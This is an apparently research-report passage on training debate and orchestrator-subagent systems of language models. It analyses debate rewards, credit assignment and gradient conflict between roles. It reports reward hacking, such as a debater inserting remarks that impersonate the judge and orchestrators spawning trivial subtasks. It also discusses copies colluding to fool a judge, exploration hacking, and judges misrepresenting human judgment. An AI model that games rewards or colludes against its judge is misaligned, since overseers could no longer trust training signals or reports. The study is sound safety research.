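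The model first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. It then debated itself to produce training data. In each debate, the program chose one side as the target and sampled two speeches at each of that side's two turns, which produced four possible endings. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in the target's side over the endings that followed from it. Each debate gave three pairs of alternative speeches, one from the first turn and two from the second. With each side of 1,252 questions as the target, this gave 7,512 pairs in each of two rounds.

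Arnesen and colleagues trained on these pairs with a modified form of Direct Preference Optimization, a method that makes the better of two outputs more likely relative to the worse. The usual form records only which output was better. Theirs also used the size of the difference, by converting the two rewards into a target probability:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-7(r_0 - r_1)}}$$

If one speech led to an average confidence of 0.7 and the other to 0.5, training pushed the model toward preferring the first with about 80% probability.

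The trained model beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. The judge, which never trained on these debates, also became four percentage points more accurate. The gain is small, but the debaters' reward did not include accuracy, and half of their training consisted of defending wrong answers.

For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant, which argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. Training made the consultant more persuasive too, but the judge became no more accurate. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge's accuracy was 77% with debate and 68% with a single consultant. Accuracy rose to 72% when the judge's verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer, were combined, and to 75% when the judge read both consultants side by side. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from hearing both sides. Rebuttal added little, since the judge was just as accurate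 when debates had only opening speeches.

Having an opponent seemed to change which habits training rewarded. The debaters came to quote 96% more words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. Success with the trained judge also had a correlation of 0.98 with success with an untrained judge for debaters, but 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned quirks of the trained judge.

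### Mathematics with a weaker judge

In the experiment on short stories, training could improve only the arguments, because the program assigned the answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model produce its own answers. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, Alice, solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and another, Bob, criticizes the solution. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes favour Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. About half of each batch trains each role, and both halves update the same weights, while the judge stays frozen. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

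When Alice trained without Bob, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob, and nearly all its solutions contained them by 60% of the way through training. With Bob present, this didn't happen, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Alice alone peaked at 72.6%, and a version trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points because, on a task with no known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall and they should stop training.

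The standard prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for defeating Alice overrode this instruction, and by late training Bob rarely conceded. In early runs Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and almost always won because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites another experiment on mathematics in which debate training raised accuracy but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

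In an accompanying post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer. Irving and colleagues had hoped for two honest debaters, but this version needs only Alice to be honest, even though the same weights also learn to play Bob.

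### Prover and estimator

A debater can also win with an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that nobody can find. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors could take impossibly long. Alice divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which to attack.

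*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes an earlier protocol that lets an honest debater win with a manageable amount of computation, but it requires debaters to write out the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep debates short. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each combination of true and false subclaims is, not find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until it reaches one a human can check. Alice gains the size of Bob's error if it is right about the direction and loses that amount if it is wrong.

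In the example, suppose for simplicity that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor. Bob can then give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still say that the whole claim is certainly false. If Alice can't locate the factor either, the subclaim it picks will be true nine times in ten. Arguing that 90% is too low gains Alice 0.1 nine times and loses 0.9 once, so on average Alice gains nothing from the obfuscation.

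The main theorem shows that Alice's reward tracks the truth. An honest prover can guarantee itself an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where *d* is the depth of the debate and ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors in the subclaims. Against any prover, some estimator using moderately more computation can hold the average reward to about that amount multiplied by the prover's accuracy. A correct argument may therefore lose if small errors in any subclaim would change its conclusion, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original paper's definition of this sensitivity.

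The guaranteed reward may be hard to learn from. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 3, it is only 1/256, while the last round alone can add or subtract almost 1. The theorem also assumes that Alice commits to a strategy before Bob finds a reply, but an update to shared weights changes both at once.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a version of the protocol on the same kind of reading questions, with separate weights for each role. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's policy hardly changed. They conclude that gradient training may not find the equilibria the theory describes. But most of their tests used a one-billion-parameter model whose subclaims often had little to do with the original claim, so the experiment barely tested the situation the theorem covers. They also trained the estimator to match the correct labels, so the two roles' rewards weren't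 opposed.

### Would the copies collude?

Strictly opposed rewards don't reinforce cooperation between two copies of one network against the judge, such as Bob overlooking Alice's false answer and Alice returning the favour when their roles are reversed. Suppose Alice has given a false answer, and the judge rejects it 80% of the time if Bob exposes the error and 30% of the time if he stays silent. Silence raises Alice's expected reward from 0.2 to 0.7 and lowers Bob's from 0.8 to 0.3. If Bob's samples include both responses, the update on his own reward tends to make exposing the error more likely. An update on the pair's total reward wouldn't favour silence either, because the total is always 1.

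Repeating the debate doesn't help the copies either, because they can't both gain by cooperating, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma they could. Irving and colleagues make the same point about debaters that remember earlier debates.

The argument covers only what the update reinforces, not what the copies already do. Suppose earlier training had left the network with a tendency to protect certain false answers. Colluding would not lower the pair's total reward, since Alice gains exactly what Bob loses. The update on Bob's reward would still discourage silence, but only if Bob sometimes objected. If he objected once in a thousand times, a group of 64 samples would include an objection only about 6% of the time, and if he never objected, training would have no objection to reinforce.

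Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, treat exploration hacking as a major gap. This is when a model avoids trying a rewarding strategy so that training won't reinforce it. They suggest, as one check, holding the policy of one debater, Alice, fixed while continuing to train the other, Bob. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the original training hadn't missed much. If the debaters share weights, developers would first have to split the network into two copies. They say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

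Brown-Cohen and Kenton concede that models which are already misaligned could easily collude to fool a judge. They argue that debate training should begin with models that don't yet collude, and that it then won't reward small steps toward collusion. This is reasonable, but it makes the method's safety depend on the training that came before it.

Rewards that don't add up to a constant weaken the argument more directly. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because the copies could tell consistent lies. In Elasky and colleagues' protocol, the critic may agree with the proposed answer, and both debaters can win. If a developer trained on such wins, both copies would be rewarded when Bob endorsed a false answer and the judge accepted it, so each copy's reward would favour collusion. Kenton and colleagues' penalties for long critiques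 also make the total vary, but Bob can avoid them alone by writing less, so they give it little reason to go easy on Alice. Some methods called debate have no opponents, so they can't rely on opposed rewards to discourage collusion. *Prepare Reasoning Language Models for Multi-Agent Debate with Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes training one model for collaborative discussion.

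### When the judge runs on the same weights

The judge could be a third instance of the debaters' network. If its weights stay frozen at their starting values, training optimizes only the debaters, who still split a fixed total reward. But a judge that shares the debaters' starting weights probably has the same blind spots. The critic's advantage, which Elasky and colleagues found necessary, would at first have to come from its instructions or from extra time to reason.

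If the judge runs on the current weights, every update to the debaters also changes the judge. A more lenient judge would help Alice exactly as much as it hurt Bob, so the debaters' rewards give no overall push toward leniency. They give no push toward accuracy either, and the judge's standards could drift as a side effect of training the debaters.

Training the judge to be accurate requires a way to score its verdicts. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes training a judge on questions with known answers. Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed because training it together with the debaters would require knowing the correct answers, and debate is meant to work without them.

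Suppose all three instances share weights and the judge earns a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. With own-reward updates, the network learns to win as either debater and to give correct verdicts as the judge. With a team-reward update, the debaters' rewards add up to a constant, so all three instances get credit only for a correct verdict. Alice can then help the team by giving an obviously wrong solution, which the judge correctly rejects. Training would optimize the team to check answers, even if the answers got worse.

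When the correct answers aren't known, a developer might reward the judge for something easier to measure, such as agreement among its repeated votes. The judge could earn that reward by always siding with Alice. Under a team-reward update, the debaters would also learn to make every case look clear-cut, whether or not the verdict was correct. Buhl and colleagues raise the related worry that any model standing in for a human judge might collude with the system in training to misrepresent human judgment. They suggest testing whether the judge can deceive in this way, but doubt that this will be enough for very capable judges.

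## Orchestrators and subagents: three ways to assign credit

When one copy of a model delegates work to others, training can assign credit in three ways. It can reward every copy for the same result, since none of them has to lose, grade each copy on its own piece of the work, or update only the copy that delegates. Developers have built systems of each kind. These systems differ in whose behaviour training reinforces, even when every copy runs on the same weights.

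### From question to answer

*SwarmBench* (2026) describes an agent swarm as a system in which a single orchestrator plans the task, creates subagents while it works, and combines their results. One example question for WideSeek-R1 asks for a table of New Zealand's national parks, with each park's founding year, area, island and regional councils. The lead agent can't look anything up itself, because its only tool creates subagents, up to ten at a time. It might ask one subagent for the list of thirteen parks, then create ten subagents to research one park each, and then three more for the remaining parks.

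Each subagent starts with a fresh context that holds its general instructions and its own subtask, but not the original question. It can search and open web pages for up to 20 turns. The lead waits until every subagent has finished and then receives only their final messages, with the reasoning removed. If a subagent reports the wrong year, the lead can't see the search that produced it. But the lead's context stays short, whereas a single agent would have to hold the pages about all thirteen parks at once.

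Gandhi and colleagues' system is more flexible. The model works by writing short Python programs, and it launches a subagent by calling a function. The subagent can return any object, such as a number or a list, which the program can store or pass to the next subagent. Subagents can launch their own subagents, so an episode forms a tree. The copy with the original task is the root, the copies it launches are its children, and a copy that launches none is a leaf.

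Zhang divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to create a subagent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. None of the papers in Zhang's survey, which runs to May 2026, explicitly trained the decision to stop.

At the end of an episode, the training program has a separate record for each copy. A child's report appears in its parent's record as something the parent read, so the update to that record changes how the parent delegates and uses reports, not how the child writes them. If $\tau_i$ is everything copy *i* wrote, the update has the form

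$$g = \sum_i w_i\, A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of copy *i*, and $w_i$ sets how much its record counts. The three designs choose these numbers differently.

### Team credit in WideSeek-R1

WideSeek-R1 uses a team-reward update. Suppose the program makes *G* attempts at a question, attempt *i* involves $N_i$ copies, and copy *a* writes $L_{i,a}$ tokens. Apart from a limit on how far one update can move the policy, the weights change in the direction

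$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{a=1}^{N_i} \frac{1}{L_{i,a}} \sum_{t=1}^{L_{i,a}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,a,t} \mid s_{i,a,t})$$

where $o_{i,a,t}$ is a token and $s_{i,a,t}$ is its context. The advantage $A_i$ has no subscript for the copy, because all the copies in an attempt share it. It comes mostly from the table's item F1. A correctly formatted table adds 0.1 to the reward and using the browsing tool adds 0.05, while excessive length costs up to 0.1. An answer in an invalid format scores zero.

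Dividing by $N_i$ gives every attempt the same total weight. Otherwise an attempt with ten subagents would contribute eleven records and an attempt with one subagent only two. Xu and colleagues added the division partly to prevent a common failure in which the lead keeps creating subagents without improving the answer. The division doesn't itself penalize delegation. If one subagent and ten subagents lead to equally good tables, both choices have an average advantage of zero, and training favours neither. But the division shrinks the lead's share of the update. With ten subagents, the lead's record counts for one-eleventh of the total, although it contains both the plan and the final table.

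On WideSearch, a benchmark of 200 questions that ask for tables, the trained multi-agent system reached an item F1 of 40.0%, while a single agent trained from the same model on the same data reached 28.1%. Before training, the model scored 31.2% with subagents and 20.1% without them, so training widened the gap only from 11.1 points to 11.9. The multi-agent system averaged 91 turns per question across all its copies, while the single agent averaged 7 of the 50 it was allowed. The multi-agent system produced a perfect table in 0.4% of attempts and the single agent in 0.3%.

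Training did improve how the system used extra subagents. The untrained system's score began to fall when ten were working in parallel, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the lead agent receiving too many conflicting reports. The trained system kept improving up to ten and created about twice as many subagents per question.

Xu and colleagues conclude from their role-swapping experiment that the best performance requires training both roles together. Trained subagents improved whole-row and whole-table accuracy more than a trained lead did. But all the trained weights came from the same joint run. Testing whether joint training was necessary would require other runs that updated only the lead or only the subagents.

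The weakness of team credit is that a subagent's advantage depends on what the others did. Xu and colleagues remove the worst cases. If the final answer has a valid format, they discard the record of any copy that ran out of context or turns, so that a failed subagent isn't rewarded for its teammates' success. But a subagent that finishes within those limits and reports a wrong fact stays in the batch. They kept the scheme simple because they expected finer credit to encourage reward hacking, where a system earns reward without doing the intended job.

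### Local credit in recursive agents

Gandhi and colleagues took that risk in Recursive Agent Optimization, which grades each copy on its own task. If $s(X)$ is the success score for task *X*, between 0 and 1, and $C(X)$ is the set of subtasks the copy delegated, its reward is

$$R(X) = s(X) + \frac{\lambda}{|C(X)|} \sum_{c \in C(X)} s(c)$$

The second part is a delegation bonus equal to λ times the children's success rate, or zero for a copy with no children. The success scores come from an exact check where one exists and otherwise from another language model judge. If neither is available, the root's success can stand in for each copy's own, which turns the method back into a form of team credit.

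The baseline *b* is the average reward of the roots in the other attempts at the same question. Every copy in the tree uses it, since different attempts create different subtasks and a subagent rarely has a direct counterpart. The update then gives each depth of the tree equal weight:

$$g = \frac{1}{D+1} \sum_{d=0}^{D} \frac{1}{N_d} \sum_{\tau \text{ at depth } d} \bigl(R(\tau) - b\bigr)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

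Here *D* is the greatest depth and $N_d$ is the number of records at depth *d* in the batch. If every root has ten children, the roots get half the total weight, compared with one-eleventh in WideSeek-R1. The same rule can also give rare events a large weight. Each batch contains 128 attempts, so if only one copy reaches the greatest depth, its record counts as much as all 128 roots together.

The clearest results come from TextCraft-Synth, a game in which crafting one item can require crafting many others first. Gandhi and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on tasks of medium difficulty and tested it on harder ones too. The recursive system solved 88% of the hard tasks, while a single agent with enough context to hold the whole task solved 20%. The single agent solved 48% when it had 25 tries at each task and any success counted. Recursion was 2.5 times faster on the hard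 tasks that both solved, because subagents could craft different items at the same time.

On 50 difficult web-research questions, recursion raised the success rate from 24% to 40%. On the questions that both systems answered, the recursive system took about 18 times as long as the single agent, since each step usually depended on the one before. On an easier task, finding one relevant email, the recursive system learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

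In another experiment, Gandhi and colleagues compared team and local credit directly. They trained some versions of the system by giving every subagent the root's reward, and others by giving each copy of the model a separate reward.

| | Depths weighted equally | All records weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy's own reward | 89% | 75% |
| Root's reward for every copy | 79% | 61% |

Local rewards raised the success rate by 10 to 14 points after 100 training steps, and equal weighting of depths raised it by 14 to 18. These results are good evidence for local credit in tasks like TextCraft-Synth, where a program can check every subtask exactly, but weaker evidence for research tasks, where a judge has to decide whether a subagent's report is right.

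The delegation bonus shows why Xu and colleagues worried about reward hacking. Gandhi and colleagues tried a version that rewarded the number of successful subagents instead of their success rate. The model started launching many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success at the real tasks collapsed after about 40 steps. Rewarding the rate kept training stable. In most of the main experiments, Gandhi and colleagues set λ to zero because the untrained model already delegated often enough to learn from.

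### The stated objective and the actual update

Gandhi and colleagues state that the method maximizes the average reward over all depths of the tree:

$$J = \frac{J_0 + J_1 + \dots + J_D}{D+1}, \qquad J_d = \sum_X P_d(X)\, V(X)$$

$V(X)$ is the expected reward of a copy that receives task *X*, and $P_d(X)$ is the probability that a task at depth *d* is *X*. Below the root, this probability depends on the weights, since copies of the model write the subtasks. By the product rule, the gradient at each depth therefore has two parts:

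$$\nabla_\theta J_d = \sum_X P_d(X)\, \nabla_\theta V(X) + \sum_X V(X)\, \nabla_\theta P_d(X)$$

The last part accounts for how a change in the weights changes which subtasks the copies create. When λ is zero, the method is an own-reward update for each copy, without the cross terms. It omits the last part because it multiplies a parent's record by the parent's own success minus the baseline, without counting the children's success. It also captures only some of the first part, because a child gets no credit for its parent's success, even when the child's report decided the outcome. The paper's appendix proves that subtracting the baseline doesn't bias the update, but that doesn't show that the update is the gradient of *J*.

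The omission seems to be an advantage. Suppose a root can delegate either useful subtasks, which succeed half the time and let the root succeed 60% of the time, or trivial ones, which always succeed but leave the root with a 40% chance of success. The stated objective averages the two depths, so it gives (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55 for useful subtasks and (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.70 for trivial ones. An update that followed *J* would therefore train the root to delegate trivial work. With λ at zero, the actual update depends only on the root's own success rate, which is 0.6 with useful subtasks and 0.4 with trivial ones, so it favours useful subtasks. At λ = 0.4, the value Gandhi and colleagues used for questions about long transcripts, the root's reward is 0.8 for both kinds of subtask.

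The drawback is that a subagent earns full reward for completing its subtask in a form the parent can't use, as long as the check or the judge accepts it. Only the reward on the parent's record encourages the model to make the pieces fit together, by writing better instructions and making better use of the reports.

### Subagents graded by their parents

Grading every subtask takes many calls to a judge, and it doesn't show whether the subtask was worth delegating. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, address both problems by having the model do its own grading. Before a child starts, its parent writes a rubric, which is a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. After the child finishes, another copy of the same model scores the result:

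$$s = g \sum_j w_j\, c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the score on criterion *j*, and *g* is 1 if the child completed the subtask and 0 otherwise. A child that fully meets a criterion with weight 0.7 and half meets one with weight 0.3 scores 0.85. The parent can't change the rubric once the child has begun, so it can't fit the criteria to the result.

The same weights write the rubric, apply it and do the work. If the final reward trained all three, lenient rubrics and poor work could reinforce each other. Lyu and colleagues therefore train rubric writing against outside evidence. They run the same subtask several times from the same starting point, and a program or an outside judge labels each result a success or a failure. The parent agent gets a higher reward when its rubric ranks the successes above the failures.

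A separate reward trains the choice of what to delegate. Each delegation's reward is the share of the tree's leaves beneath it if the whole task succeeds, and zero if it fails. The reward counts all leaves equally, so a delegation's share can grow if the copies below it split the same work into more pieces. Of every 20 updates, 16 train solving, two train delegation and two train rubric writing.

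With a four-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 74.3% on TextCraft-Synth, compared with 68.9% for the method of Gandhi and colleagues under the same conditions. On a set of text games that require coordination, it averaged 65.1%, compared with 51.9% for theirs. It also needed about a quarter as many calls to the outside judge. Rubrics from a model that had not been trained to write them helped on TextCraft-Synth but not on the coordination games. Training a model to write the rubrics raised the coordination score from 51.1% to 60.3%, and adding the reward for delegation raised it to 65.1%. The delegation reward made no clear difference on TextCraft-Synth.

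Lyu and colleagues argue that learning to judge subtasks makes the model better at solving them, because the same weights do both. Their results only partly support this. When they trained the model to write rubrics but kept grading each copy as Gandhi and colleagues had, the score rose from 68.9% to 72.5% on TextCraft-Synth but fell from 51.9% to 45.6% on the coordination games. On those games, the training helped only when they also used the trained rubrics as rewards.

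### Training only the orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot, describes a way to avoid dividing credit among subagents. In Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), the company trained only the orchestrator and used frozen earlier checkpoints of the model as subagents. The training program treats a subagent's report as an observation, like the result of a web search, and leaves the subagent's own tokens out of the update. In the general formula, $w_i$ is zero for every copy except the orchestrator.

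Moonshot gives two reasons for this. Training all the copies together can be unstable, because each one has to adapt to others that keep changing. It is also hard to tell which copies deserve credit for a shared result. Freezing the subagents solves the first problem and avoids the second. If φ stands for the subagents' fixed weights, the expected reward is a function $J(\theta, \varphi)$, and the policy gradient on the orchestrator's tokens is its exact gradient in θ. This gradient leaves out no cross terms, because the frozen subagents are part of the environment and changing θ doesn't change how they behave.

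The environment changes in stages, because Moonshot started with small subagents to save computing power and later switched to larger ones. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) also trains an orchestrator with frozen subagents, and rewards it for good results, low cost and plans that the subagents can carry out.

An orchestrator that is bad at delegating may do better by working alone. If it then stops delegating, it produces no examples from which to learn to delegate well. Moonshot calls this serial collapse and counters it with an extra reward:

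$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

$r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result, and $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. On its own, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ leads to spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. $r_{\text{finish}}$ therefore rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. The orchestrator can exploit this reward too, by assigning trivial subtasks that are easy to complete, as the experiment with the delegation bonus showed. Moonshot gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so only the final result counts by the end of training.

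The method also limits how long an episode may take, measured in critical steps:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right)$$

At each stage *t*, this adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to create three subagents, which then take 4, 6 and 20 steps. The stage counts as 21 critical steps. If the same 30 steps were divided evenly, it would count as only 11, so the limit encourages a balanced division of work. A fourth subagent that did ten steps of useless work would not change the count, so the measure gives pointless delegation no credit for speed but does not penalize the wasted computation.

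On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4% with subagents and 60.6% as a single agent. A single agent that discarded its history when its context filled up scored 74.9%, so much of the difference came from the limits of a single context. On WideSearch, subagents raised item F1 from 72.7% to 79.0%, and the system reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. These results compare a team with a single agent, so they can't show whether freezing the subagents works better than training them.

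The design limits what training can fix. If the subagents tend to report outdated figures, the orchestrator can learn to ask for dates or to have two subagents look up the same fact, but the update never applies to the subagents' reports. The orchestrator may also come to rely on the habits of the subagents it trained with.

### One tree under all three designs

Suppose a root needs two dates and asks a different child for each. Child A returns the right date and child B returns a wrong one. The final answer and each subtask score 1 if correct and 0 if not. Other attempts at the question succeeded half the time, so the baseline is 0.5. The root may repeat B's mistake in its answer, or it may notice the mistake and find the date another way. The table shows each copy's advantage, leaving out bonuses and the division by the standard deviation.

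| Final answer | Design | Root | Child A (right) | Child B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Team credit | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Local credit | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Orchestrator only | −0.5 | no update | no update |
| Right | Team credit | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right | Local credit | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right | Orchestrator only | +0.5 | no update | no update |

Team credit discourages A's correct search when the final answer is wrong and reinforces B's mistake when the final answer is right. Local credit reinforces A's search and discourages B's mistake in either case. Training only the orchestrator reinforces its decisions when it recovers from B's mistake and discourages them when it doesn't.

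The three methods also weight the records differently. With one root and two children, each record counts for a third of the update in WideSeek-R1. If each depth gets equal weight, the root counts for half and each child for a quarter, provided the other attempts have the same shape. In Kimi K2.5, only the root counts toward the update.

Errors in team credit partly cancel over many attempts. Suppose the final answer is right 70% of the time when B is right and 30% when B is wrong. Under team credit, B's average reward is then 0.4 higher when it is right than when it is wrong. That difference falls to zero if the root never uses B's date. Under local credit, the difference is 1 whether or not the root uses the date. Team credit is therefore a noisy measure of whether a child's work mattered to the result, while local credit is a clear measure of whether the child did what its parent asked,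 whether or not the request was useful.

A delegation bonus with λ = 0.4 would add 0.2 to the root's reward, because half of its children succeeded. If half the children also succeeded in the other attempts, the baseline would rise by 0.2 too and the root's advantage would not change. Under the method of Lyu and colleagues, B would score zero only if the model's own grading caught the mistake. The reward for delegation does not depend on the mistake. Each child is one of two leaves, so if the final answer is right, the root's request to B earns the same 0.5 as its request to A.

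### What developers have disclosed

Moonshot has published the most about training an orchestrator. In Zhang's survey of public material up to 4 May 2026, it was the clearest case of a developer training a model to coordinate subagents. Its later pages describe the same approach. The help page *K2.6 Agent Swarm* explains that reinforcement learning improves only the orchestrator while the subagents stay frozen. It lists rewards for the final result, parallel work and completed subtasks. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page, which offers a version based on the newer K3 model, also names PARL as the training method. The July technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks.

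OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding tools that run several agents at once, and Anthropic has described an experiment in which sixteen copies of Claude built a C compiler together. Zhang found public material on how the agents in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code run, but not on whether they were trained to coordinate with reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues also put question marks beside both products in a table showing which systems use reinforcement learning and which train the root and subagents together. A model can manage subagents by following instructions, without training on team episodes, so we can't infer from the existence of these products which kind of credit, if any, shaped how their agents work together.

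## How training in one role changes the others

Freezing the subagents, as Moonshot does, keeps them the same while the orchestrator learns. If they ran on the current weights, everything the orchestrator learned would change them too, even under a scheme that gave their own records no credit. The size of this side effect depends on the roles' gradients. Let $g_A$ be the direction in which changing the weights most quickly raises the reward earned through role A, and $g_B$ the same for role B. A small step of size η along $g_A$ changes the reward earned through B by about

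$$\Delta J_B \approx \eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

If the weight updates that improve roles A and B point in roughly the same direction, training in A also improves B. Researchers pool data in the hope of such transfer, and SPIRAL shows that it can reach well beyond the training task, since training on games improved the model's mathematics. If the updates are at right angles, a small step for A leaves B about as good as before. If they partly oppose each other, training in A makes B worse, which researchers call interference.

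### Three voters and an aggregator

Suppose three voters each solve a problem in 2,000 tokens, and an aggregator picks the final answer in 200. All four instances run on the same weights and receive the team's reward. For simplicity, assume the tokens of each output together push the weights by one unit, in direction $v$ for a voter and $a$ for the aggregator. The two directions partly conflict, with $v \cdot a = -0.6$. The gradient of the team's reward is the sum of the four pushes, $3v + a$, and three of them come from the voters.

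Many training programs instead average each output's loss over its own tokens. This divides each voter's push by 2,000 and the aggregator's by 200. The voters' combined push is then 3/2,000 and the aggregator's is 1/200, so the voters' share of the total falls to 23%. The table shows the effect of a unit step on the team's reward, split by role.

| Voters' share of the update | Through the voters | Through the aggregator | Team total |
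|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (each output averaged over its own tokens) | −0.69 | +0.63 | −0.06 |
| 50% (both roles weighted equally) | +0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 75% (every token weighted equally) | +1.80 | −0.20 | +1.60 |

In the first row, every role gets credit for the team's reward, but the update makes the team slightly worse because the voters lose more than the aggregator gains. In the last row, the team improves fastest, but the aggregator gets worse. If the roles conflicted less, the first row's update would also help the team, but more slowly than the last row's.

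### How often roles conflict

Researchers met this trade-off before they trained teams of language models. Terry and colleagues proved that one labelled policy can play every role, but the proof doesn't show whether the roles' updates help or hinder each other during training. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) found that the effect of sharing weights among all agents depended heavily on the environment. Their method groups agents by abilities and goals and shares weights only within a group.

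*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared two simple games, one that rewards agents for choosing different actions and one that rewards them for choosing the same action. With 16 agents, separate networks averaged 0.64 in the first game, while a shared network with agent labels averaged 0.13. In the second game, a shared network without labels scored a perfect 1.00 and separate networks scored 0.07.

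The labelled network had the information it needed for the first game, but its updates for different agents pointed partly in opposite directions. When Tessera and colleagues removed everything from the input except the label, the updates were nearly at right angles to each other and performance improved. This suggests the conflict arose because agents saw much the same thing but had to respond differently.

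In language models, gradients for different jobs may be closer to right angles. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) reports this for one model's reasoning and tool-use tokens, and describes the joint update as a compromise that suits neither. By the formula above, such updates don't undo each other, but each reduces the other's effect, because common optimizers such as AdamW keep the size of each step roughly constant. Two equal gradients at right angles each produce about 71% of the movement they would produce alone.

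A single angle between two tasks' gradients, computed over the whole network, can also hide a conflict, because agreement in some parts of the network can cancel conflict in others. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed nearly at right angles throughout joint training, yet the model later got worse at mathematics.

### Thirty-six training runs

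Zeng and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of shared and separate weights in language-model workflows. They trained three workflows on mathematics and code, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Voting has three voters and an aggregator, as in the example above. In Orch-Workers, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write candidate solutions, and a synthesizer writes the final answer. In Eval-Opt, a generator writes an answer, and an evaluator accepts it or sends it back with a critique. The generator gets up to three attempts on mathematics and two on code.

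Each combination had one run with a single adapter for all roles and one with an adapter for each type of role, which makes 36 runs. (The three voters, or the three workers, share an adapter even in the second arrangement.) Every role's reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. As a control, Zeng and colleagues trained a single model to answer alone, then put it in every role of each workflow without further training. On mathematics with 1.7 billion parameters, the accuracies were:

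| Workflow | Untrained | Trained with one shared adapter | Trained with one adapter per role | Singly trained model in every role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eval-Opt | 28.7% | 50.5% | 57.6% | 48.4% |
| Voting | 31.2% | 46.5% | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| Orch-Workers | 32.1% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 58.5% |

The model trained alone scored 49.9% when it answered alone. Each accuracy figure for a trained model comes from the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, chosen on the same problems used to measure accuracy. Because each run used only one random seed, Zeng and colleagues treat differences below about two percentage points as ties.

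Training improved all 18 combinations, whether or not the roles shared an adapter. On code, when both arrangements had trained for a similar number of steps, separate adapters clearly beat a shared one only in Eval-Opt at the two smaller sizes.

### Short outputs and large gradients

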